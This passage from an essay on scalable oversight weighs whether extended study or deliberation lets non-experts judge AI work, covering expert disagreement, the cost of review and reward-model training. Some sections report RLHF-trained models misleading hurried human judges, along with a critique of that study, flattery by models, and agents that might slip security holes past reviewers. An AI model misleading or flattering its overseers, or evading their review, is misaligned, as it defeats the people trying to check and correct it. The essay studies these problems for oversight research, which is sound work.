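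The MIT Press Reader article is sceptical. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have struggled to remember which was which. In an early version, students who wrote their reasons straight after each jam agreed with the experts better, but there were only five of them. One might also ask why a student should agree with an expert about what tastes nice. A later experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoids that objection by judging each choice by the student's own later opinion. Students who gave reasons before choosing a poster chose differently from the others and were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later.

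Attempts to extend the finding have had mixed results. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, for four seconds per fact. Some then spent four minutes listing reasons for and against, some simply thought, some did a distracting task and some answered at once. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. They also describe an experiment in which people who thought about their reasons predicted the winners of college basketball games less accurately than people who relied on gut feeling. That result is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, because the predictions can be checked against who won.

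The kind of task seems to matter. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that explicit reasoning made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. This fits both the jam and the Fermi questions, but it only helps a developer who can tell in advance which kind of task an overseer has.

The claim that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted has not held up. In one early experiment, 60% of distracted people picked the best of four cars, against 25% of those who deliberated. *On making the right choice* reports a replication with 399 people that found no advantage for either distraction or deliberation, and a meta-analysis that traced the earlier successes to small samples. But people in these experiments usually had to deliberate from memory, after seeing the facts briefly and only once. In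 a second experiment by Thorsteinson and Withrow, people given a memory aid decided better than people who deliberated without one. An overseer would normally have the work in front of them and wouldn't have to rely on memory.

### Two days later

Overseers of AI systems rarely get to revisit a rating. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to let them. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If an email on a related subject arrived later, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked whether they would change their rating. In two weeks, the study collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

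Most of the changes were downward. People changed their trust rating for the answer 40 times, and 32 of those changes lowered it. They lowered their accuracy rating 20 times and raised it 3 times. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and with eight people and five qualities tested, that result could easily be due to chance. Asking people whether they have changed their minds also encourages them to say yes.

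The interviews are more informative than the ratings. One participant confidently repeated to colleagues what ChatGPT had said about a workplace policy, and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that people revised their ratings because they had tried the advice, checked it or reviewed the context, not simply because time had passed.

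The warehouse owner's contract raises questions of all these kinds. Comparing the liability cap with the cost of a lost week is a Fermi estimate, and finding out whether a clause on page forty undoes the cap takes reading. An hour should help a great deal with both. Deciding how much risk he is comfortable with is more like rating the jam, and writing out his reasons might change his rating without improving it. Judging whether a court would enforce the cap is more like checking a political claim. He can search for the answer, but he may end up overconfident because he doesn't yet have a lawyer's sense of which sources to trust.

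## Whether a year of study can replace expertise

To test directly whether a year of study can replace expertise, researchers could pay business owners to study law for a year, then compare their ratings of contracts with those of experienced lawyers. That would be slow and expensive. The closest evidence comes from people who had about half an hour to work on a hard question, and from a sociologist who spent decades among physicists without becoming a physicist.

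### Half an hour with the open web

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The team built it for experiments on scalable oversight and hired 61 people who had or were working towards a PhD in one of these sciences. A specialist wrote each question, two others in the same field answered it, then three people with expertise in a different field tried it. These non-experts could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. They spent an average of 37 minutes on each question.

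The specialists got 65% right and the non-experts 34%. Each question had four options, so some of those right answers were luck. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Their accuracy *a* is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

By this formula, the non-experts knew the answers to about 12% of the questions and the specialists to about 53%. The non-experts were clever and scientifically trained, but they made little progress in half an hour of searching. The specialists were not very reliable either, though their score rises to 74% if we discount the errors they later recognised as plain mistakes.

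Question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and non-experts got wrong, which widened the gap between the two groups. The "diamond" subset of 198 questions, on which AI developers usually report results, widens it further because the team chose questions that specialists had answered correctly and most non-experts had not. The gap also varied by subject. Specialists beat non-experts by 72% to 31% in chemistry but only by 67% to 43% in biology, perhaps because more of the biology could be looked up.

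A working year contains about 4,000 half-hours, and a physicist with a question about organic synthesis spends the first one learning the terms. Accuracy might stay flat for weeks and then climb steeply, which a test that stops after 37 minutes can't show. Every specialist in the experiment was once a non-expert, so study does close the gap if it lasts long enough and includes teachers, exams and laboratory work. For most of them, that took closer to eight years than one. Shah's business owner has an easier task in one respect, because he needs to learn only the law that bears on his contract.

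### Talking like a physicist

In the 1970s, Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves. He went to their meetings, interviewed them and argued with them for decades, but he did no physics himself. He and his colleague Robert Evans used the term "interactional expertise" for what he had acquired, the ability to talk about a specialism as its members do. They contrasted it with "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work.

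*Nature* reported a test of the idea in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and a second physicist in the field answered them, as did Collins. One question was whether a laser interferometer could detect a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins.

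This is the best real-life support for the study premise, since it suggests that a person can learn to reason about a technical field without being able to work in it, and an overseer doesn't have to work in the field either. But the test had only nine judges, and the questions needed no mathematics. It also measured whether specialists could tell Collins's answers from a colleague's, not whether Collins could find the mistake in a new paper, which is closer to what an overseer does.

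Collins also had far more than a year, and he did not get his expertise from books. He and Evans consider knowledge gained from reading a field's papers a lesser kind, because readers can't tell which papers the field takes seriously. Collins's example is a paper that Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational wave research, published in a physics journal in 1996. It reported a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it would look like any other paper, but physicists in the field had stopped paying attention to Weber's results years before.

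An owner who spent his year talking to commercial lawyers would therefore probably learn more than one who spent it with textbooks. But when an AI system works on something no human specialist understands, the overseer has no experts to talk to except the system he is supposed to be judging.

### What only practice teaches

Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for experience to produce judgment that people can trust. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues people notice predict what happens, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead don't, and their long experience makes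 them confident but not accurate.

People can learn the wrong lesson from bad feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues. He was usually right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself.

A year of reading can give the warehouse owner a lot of feedback, because law books are full of decided cases. He can read the clause and the facts, guess how the court ruled, and check his guess against the ruling. After several hundred cases he should be fairly good at predicting whether a court would enforce the cap on the supplier's liability. But he can't learn this way how often such a clause causes trouble, since reported cases include only disputes that went to court. He also won't learn how hard a supplier will fight for the cap, which a practising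 lawyer finds out within days, every time the other side returns a draft.

A lawyer's experience also has gaps. Julian Nyarko, who teaches contracts at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that few people have hard data on which provisions are risky. Many disputes settle before litigation, and when one reaches court, it is hard to tell whether a particular clause changed the result. His interviewer, a former general counsel, recalled constantly spending time on limits to liability. The owner's clause is one of these limits, and a lawyer may negotiate such clauses for twenty years without finding out how much they were worth. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the lawyer should have good instincts about what the supplier will accept, but perhaps no better instincts than a careful amateur about how much protection the client needs.

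*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) draws a similar distinction using a different argument. It finds that legal uses of AI are easy to evaluate when correct answers are easy to identify and the relevant information is observable. A year of study could replace expertise in roughly the same circumstances.

However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and the owner has time to do without it. He can list the possible losses and estimate the size of each, whereas an experienced lawyer would feel that the cap was too low. It is unclear whether slow analysis can make up for the missing intuition. That seems most likely when the owner can write down everything that matters, and least likely when the lawyer's main advantage is noticing that a clause is missing.

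### When the experts cannot settle it

The study premise uses the expert's judgment as the standard, but on some work experts can't agree on a judgment even after years of effort. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with Samuel Ferguson, of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pile of oranges. The proof ran to about 250 pages, plus extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees, who ran out of energy after about four years. The head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify the calculations. Hales then organised a project to check every step by computer, which finished in 2014 and confirmed the proof.

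The dispute over the abc conjecture is harder to attribute to exhaustion. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of about 500 pages of the conjecture, which concerns how the prime factors of two numbers relate to those of their sum. The proof depended on a theory he had developed himself. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in 2018 and concluded that one essential step did not work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. His institute's journal published the proof in 2021, and the two sides still disagreed. A newcomer who spent a year studying the theory would have to learn it from somebody, and would probably end up agreeing with that teacher.

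In 2020 Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs because no other people knew the area well enough to vouch for it, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. The check took half a year and found the proof correct. According to the same article, specialists in one branch of mathematics often can barely follow the abstracts in another, so expertise is already narrow.

Mathematical questions at least have correct answers, even when experts disagree about them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists separately rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages, written as if from people in distress. They had shared instructions and a rubric covering eight aspects of each response. Their agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share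 of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between the raters or noise. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the bare minimum.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer does the most damage, and least about ADHD. Some were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A measure like this can also look poor when all the responses are about equally good, because there is little real variation to detect, but the differences in harshness show that this isn't the whole explanation. In interviews, the psychiatrists expressed different views of their job. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture.

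If an overseer studied psychiatry for a year and then disagreed with two of these three people, it would be hard to say that the study had failed. More study might only make him better at arguing for one school's views. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that no clinician holds, and a reward model trained on the average would learn that compromise.

Experts agree much more when the question has a findable answer, which gives an overseer a clearer standard to aim for. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), legal experts coded answers from AI research tools as correct, incomplete or hallucinated. A second expert who recoded 48 of them gave the same label 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77.

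### Where thinking is the only test

In an essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Success in what he calls "number-go-up" tasks can be measured, for example by how fast a program runs. Normal science is harder to judge, but experiments provide evidence against bad ideas, and he thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating it. In conceptual research there may be nothing to measure and no experiment to run, so people have to read the argument and think about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak test.

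The value of a year of study depends on the kind of work being judged. An overseer who wants to know whether a program got faster can run it, and a year of computer science would add little. In ordinary science, a year of study might teach him which experiment would expose a false claim, so that someone could run it. In conceptual work, the year gives him more time to use the only method available, which has left specialists divided. Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their own field is good.

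Some of the judgments developers most want fall into this last group. For example, whether a safety argument for a new system omits an important danger is partly a conceptual question, and if the overseer gets it wrong, there may be no experiment that exposes the mistake in time. A year of study therefore helps least on some of the questions where a mistake would be most serious.

Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually knows that the colleague was trying to get it right, and human peer review tacitly relies on this a great deal. Readers also pick up clues from the writing. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, emphasising the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that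 signal". In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment has changed, so the old cues no longer predict quality. Experts therefore lose part of their advantage over someone who has studied the field for a year, but only because the experts' own judgment has got worse.

### Once the model passes the experts

Nyarko and his colleagues recently recruited 16 law professors who taught contracts from the same book. The professors wrote 40 questions of the sort students ask after class, then answered one another's questions. They then compared pairs of answers, one from a professor and one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's answer about 75% of the time. The model did as well as the best professor in the study, and each of the 16 professors preferred its answers on average.

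The professors answered under a time limit and without research, because the team wanted to imitate office hours. The model beat their hurried answers, but the team didn't test whether the professors would catch up if they had a week. Length and other surface features explained part of the model's advantage, but a sizeable gap remained. Nyarko's impression was that the model's answers were more complete and more often covered exceptions to exceptions. By December 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also well behind the best models.

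More encouragingly for an overseer, the professors could choose between answers that were better than their own. People can often recognise good work they could not have produced, and if a year of law gave the owner this ability, he would not need to match the model. But the study recorded preferences, and the professors could have preferred a thorough answer that was wrong on a point they didn't check. Nyarko says even academics disagree about what makes a good contract. A more demanding test would be to plant errors in the model's answers and count how many the professors catch.

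It mattered that the professors didn't know who had written what. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated legal documents that the researchers labelled sometimes as human work and sometimes as AI work. Participants favoured the version labelled human in 35 comparisons and the one labelled AI in 7, with no preference in 33. The students favoured the human label 21 to 2. The lawyers still favoured it, by 14 to 5, though their training may have weakened the prejudice.

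Mathematics is a cleaner case because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so we can study separately how long people take to understand it. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted the proof.

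Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case of the result in August, then studied the full proof and wrote an exposition of it. Scott Aaronson (2026) linked to the exposition on 8 November in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, so the reading and writing took them less than three months, and possibly much less. The four were about as well prepared as anyone alive. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had known of the proof for several weeks but did not yet understand it. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had followed the argument, and he joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

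An earlier attempt shows why the certificate matters. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof of the same conjecture, written by humans for human readers. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", but it was wrong. A non-expert with a year to study both proofs might well have found the 2019 one more convincing.

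Lean changes what people have to learn to check a proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, as Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) points out. For many theorems this is far easier than following the proof. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's model Claude in November 2026, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and a diligent student could learn to read the definition in a year. A year of study is therefore most likely to be enough when a formal check is available, because the check reduces the overseer's task to something that can be learned in that time. A contract has no equivalent check, since nobody can write down in advance everything the owner wants from it.

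Understanding why a theorem is true can take much longer. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, and Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper too badly written to read without AI help, and she had a model assemble a key claim from pieces scattered through the text. Two weeks after OpenAI announced an earlier AI proof, a 166-page one about the equations of fluid flow, mathematicians believed it was correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

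Better writing would fix some of this, but length is a separate obstacle. Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with no version for human readers, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A year is too short even for an expert, since reading one line a second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would take about 600 days.

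An expert can shorten a proof for later readers, though. One of OpenAI's October papers took 49 pages to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had cut the argument to half a page. He first had to do the slow work of understanding the proof, but later readers can start from the half page.

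## What long deliberation costs in training

Shah conceded that giving overseers a year is too expensive in practice, but the expense depends heavily on whether they spend the time studying a field or thinking about each item. An overseer who spends a year studying contract law can use what he learned on every contract he rates afterwards. If he also needs five hours to think about a contract, he has to spend another five on the next one.

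### A year once, or five hours every time

Suppose a developer needs judgments in *D* fields. Studying a field takes *S* hours, and the overseers then make *N* judgments at *t* hours each. The total number of hours is

$$H = D \cdot S + N \cdot t$$

Suppose training covers a single field, with a working year of study (2,000 hours) and 100,000 judgments, about three times the number of prompts for which OpenAI's contractors ranked GPT-3's answers.

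| Time per judgment | Hours of study | Hours of judging | Total hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2,000 | 3,333 | 5,333 | 2.7 |
| 5 hours | 2,000 | 500,000 | 502,000 | 251 |

Study makes up more than a third of the total time when each judgment takes two minutes, but 0.4% when each takes five hours. At five hours per judgment, the judging alone takes 250 working years.

A year of study, or 2,000 hours, can save time overall if it makes the overseer's later judgments fast enough. It would have to save more than 72 seconds per judgment if he makes 100,000 of them, and more than two hours per judgment if he makes only 1,000.

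At $50 an hour, the year of study costs $100,000, which any AI laboratory can afford. The 500,000 hours of judging cost $25 million, which a leading developer could also afford, but that would pay for only 100,000 verdicts. Reinforcement learning requires a rating for every attempt the model makes. If a training run produced ten million attempts, five hours of thought about each would take 25,000 working years and cost $2.5 billion, the kind of expense developers use reward models to avoid.

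The formula also assumes that one person per field is enough. Doing 500,000 hours of judging in a year would take 250 people, and all of them would have to study first, adding another 500,000 hours. For contracts, hiring 250 lawyers would be simpler. A developer would train that many amateurs only in a field with too few experts to hire.

### The budget for one action

Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that scalable oversight matters mainly when people could understand any single action if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes far too many actions for that. Discussions of how to oversee advanced AI often assume instead that no human could understand the system's actions. One example from the discussion under Shlegeris's post is an AI agent that fixes a bug, runs some tests and submits its changes to a shared code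 base. A reviewer has to rate the work and check that the agent hasn't added a security hole. Given a week, the reviewer could go through everything the agent did, but nobody will pay for a week of review per bug.

Shlegeris thinks much of the risk from AI comes from early systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that would go undetected even if the project spent its whole budget on checking it. He finds it very plausible that the action would get past a reviewer with a realistic budget. Say a project has $1 billion, spends a tenth of it on oversight, and has ten million actions to review. That leaves $10 per action, or 12 minutes at $50 an hour. The whole billion, spent on one action, would buy 10,000 working years. (Christiano found it unclear what one person thinking for 10,000 years would mean, but 10,000 people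 working for a year is easy enough to picture.)

Shlegeris therefore wants methods that improve the trade-off between the quality of human oversight and the resources it takes. A tool that lets a reviewer find problems in 12 minutes that used to take an hour would count as progress, even if an unlimited investigation would have found the same problems. He also suggests measuring this trade-off, for instance when people audit code for backdoors.

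He concedes that the distinction disappears when an action is subtle enough. If understanding it would take more resources than the whole project, it makes no difference whether people call the job impractical or impossible. His argument also depends on something like the study premise, that enough time would settle the matter. That is reasonable for most code changes, but less so for Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, which specialists still disagreed about after years of study.

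Another commenter asked what it would mean to understand a single action, such as one left turn by an AI solving a maze. The reply was that for a maze, it is probably enough to judge where the AI ends up and how long the route was. The choice of unit affects both terms in *N·t*. A reviewer who rates finished code changes makes far fewer judgments than one who rates every command the agent ran, but each judgment takes longer.

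### Throughput and latency

Oversight can be too slow because its throughput is too low or its latency is too high. Throughput is the number of judgments overseers can deliver in a given period on a given budget, and latency is the time each one takes. Hiring more people increases throughput but doesn't reduce latency. If 1,000 overseers each think for five hours per item, the developer gets an average of 200 judgments an hour but still waits five hours for each one.

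Slow ratings are a problem in training because the model keeps changing. In online training, the model produces a batch of outputs, overseers rate them, and the updated model produces the next batch. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and in each one 1,000 overseers rate one output apiece. If each rating takes two minutes, the developer waits a little over three hours in total. If each takes five hours, the overseers finish about one round per working day, and the same training takes five months. The developer could keep training the model while the overseers deliberate, but their ratings would then apply to an older version's outputs. Shlegeris notes that online training works worse when ratings arrive late.

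He also considers agents that need approval before they do something potentially catastrophic. They may have to wait for the review, which makes them less useful. A year of study doesn't cause this delay if the overseer completes it in advance. But if a new question needed its own year of study, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the overseer finished.

### What hurried judgments cost

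Keeping *t* at a few minutes saves money, but RLHF-trained models misled judges who worked that quickly in a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. For the reading questions, the team hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Another 10 people, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, judged programs. The team drew 250 questions for each task and collected judgments of the model's work from before and after RLHF. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version had produced the work.

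The judges made more mistakes when evaluating the model after RLHF. On the reading questions, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general-purpose one. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have given a 50% error rate, lower than the judges' 58.5% with the task-specific reward model. On programs, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

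Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540) and tried slightly more tests. When the team rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

More recent work has weakened the case that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), found what they consider major bugs in the original study's code. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to answer the question in roughly 87% of cases. It could therefore learn to be persuasive but had little chance of learning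 to be correct. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either, though those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. They tried this with only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text may therefore not be the only cause of the original result.

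The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in production systems that learned from users' reactions. On the related problem of flattery, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that human raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for excessive flattery. The 2024 experiment's results on human raters are also still relevant, because people with three minutes often accepted a persuasive wrong answer, however the model came to write it. The critique leaves open how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

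Three minutes per judgment can be enough if the overseer reads a document once and then judges many answers about it. The unhurried readers in the experiment by Pang and colleagues also averaged about three minutes per question, because they read each passage once and then answered 20 questions about it. They were usually right. The comparison is rough, since nobody was arguing for the wrong answers, but a developer who has each overseer judge 20 answers about the same document gets a much better-informed judge for the same money.

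### What an expert's verdict costs

Developers already pay for slow expert judgments when they test models. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations. On the 220 released tasks, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. At median wages, each task cost $361 to do and $86 to review, though the team thought its highly experienced experts would cost more. At 109 minutes each, 100,000 judgments would take 91 working years.

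Review time also limits how much anyone gains from using the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals if nobody checked its work. If a professional reviewed each attempt and redid the ones that weren't good enough, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, partly because GPT-5's work beat the human version only 39% of the time. But even if every attempt had been good enough, the professional would have spent 109 minutes reviewing instead of 404 minutes working, a speedup of at most 3.7 times. As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the total time.

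The experts' reviews were not conclusive either, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time and was much cheaper, but they still recommended using human graders.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) required even more time per verdict. The researchers had AI agents reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and found that an expert could take tens of hours to grade one attempt. At 20 hours each, grading all 646 runs by hand would have taken more than six working years. They used a language model instead, at about $66 per attempt. Measured against human grades, the model's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random grading. F1 combines how often a grader's passes are right with how many of the true passes it finds.

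The automated judge relied on 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria that the team and the papers' authors had written beforehand, which took several weeks per paper. The team estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check any one criterion in less than 15 minutes. Like a year of study, such a list takes a long time to produce but can be reused for every later attempt.

By October 2026, some researchers were testing models on GDPval-style work without expert graders. *Joules-to-GDP (2026)* uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare each AI attempt with an expert's, and *WorkFactory (2026)* has a model pick the better of two submissions on GDPval-AA, a later version of the test. In a check for *Joules-to-GDP*, three judge models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, about as often as the human experts agreed. However, models can agree because they make the same mistake.

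### A queue of security flaws

In some jobs people still do most of the checking, and work piles up waiting for them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude since April 2026 to find security flaws in open-source software. In early November the project's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws, but also calls human review "the rate limiting step". Outside security firms had reviewed about one in six of Claude's 37,966 candidates.

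Judging the reports is only part of the bottleneck Anthropic describes, which also includes designing and deploying the patches. Patrick Garrity, who compiled the count of 217 for VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), doubts that the flaws are as important as Anthropic suggested. Attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws he credits to the company.

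His figures also illustrate the harm of delay. Between 8 September and 2 November, findings grew by nearly 12,000 and fixes by 15, while duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. A correct verdict has very little value once somebody else has found and fixed the flaw, and Garrity had warned that this becomes more likely the longer a finding waits.

In October Anthropic launched a service that sends AI security findings to open-source maintainers who ask for them, without human review. Professional testers had assessed 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had analysed 34 reports by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, Infosecurity Magazine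 reported. The service shortens Anthropic's queue, but maintainers now have to check the findings themselves.

How long overseers need depends partly on what the AI provides. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Help Net Security, says that when a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify it right away. The engineer can run the attack to see whether it works, without reconstructing the AI's reasoning.

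### Fewer, more expensive labels

A developer could also give overseers more time to deliberate if the model learned more from each verdict. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models turn out to need fewer examples in reinforcement learning, the best way to train a powerful system might be to collect far fewer labels than developers do now and spend much more on each. He thinks people often overlook this, and he wants research on how the trade-off between the quality and quantity of labels changes as models grow.

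Making 100,000 two-minute judgments takes 3,333 hours, enough time for 667 five-hour ones. That isn't obviously too few, since the simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 picks, although a backflip is much simpler to learn than contract drafting. A commenter pointed Shlegeris to an experiment in which larger reinforcement learning models learned from fewer samples. The experiment involved several agents acting together, so it is only indirect evidence about language models that learn from human judgments. If the same holds for language models, the cost premise will weaken as models grow, because developers will need fewer judgments while each one takes longer to reach.

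## Paying for a few long judgments and predicting the rest

A developer who can afford a few thousand five-hour judgments but needs millions of ratings could train a reward model on the long judgments to predict what an overseer would conclude about any new item after five hours. The developer would then train the AI system on those predictions. This is the most direct version of the substitution premise. It is ordinary RLHF, except that the overseer spends much longer on each example.

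### The loop

A developer training an AI system to write contracts might start by having it draft clauses for thousands of invented deals. Overseers spend five hours on each of a random sample of the clauses, looking up the law and working out what the clause could cost. A reward model trained on their verdicts then scores every clause the system writes during the next stretch of training. By the end of that stretch, the system's clauses no longer resemble the ones the overseers read, so the developer has overseers judge a sample of the new ones and updates the reward model. These steps repeat until the clauses stop improving or the budget runs out.

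Christiano described an early version of this approach in a 2014 essay about an AI system, Arthur, and its overseer, Hugh. Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, acts on those predictions, and records what happens. Hugh can later rate any action at any past step, and Arthur updates its predictions. Arthur doesn't wait for these ratings, so Hugh could spend a week on one decision while Arthur makes thousands more.

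Christiano thought Arthur wouldn't try to manipulate the ratings, because Arthur chooses each action for the rating he expects it to get, regardless of how the action might affect Hugh's later ratings. Christiano called the idea promising but wouldn't have used it when the stakes were high.

The loop works only if a model can predict slow judgments. The 2018 attempt had little success, but one of its best algorithms didn't use the wording of the question. Today's reward models are usually language models, which do use the wording and may contain more knowledge of the subject than the overseer has.

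### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Quick judgments are also useful, so the developer has to decide how to divide the budget between quick and long ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this with two-answer questions about science, reading comprehension and everyday situations. They priced a correct label at $1 and a cheap one at 10 cents. The cheap labels came from a language model with half a billion parameters and contained many mistakes. A model with 8 billion parameters learned from the cheap labels first, then the correct ones. For each budget, they looked for the split that made this larger model most accurate on new questions.

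| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on very small budgets, and buying only correct ones worked best on large budgets. A mixture was best in between, when the budget covered enough cheap labels for the model to learn nearly all it could from them but not enough correct ones. At $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, and they took up about half the money. The pattern changed little when Mallen and Belrose varied the price of cheap labels. They also tried saving the correct labels for questions the model was still unsure about after the first stage. At $257 this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but someone has to provide those labels in the middle of training.

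Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 correct labels brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter model's ability, but even 1,024 did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten correct labels, though OpenAI's earlier training may have made that test especially easy for it. These results support Shlegeris's suggestion of fewer, more expensive labels more directly than the multi-agent experiment did.

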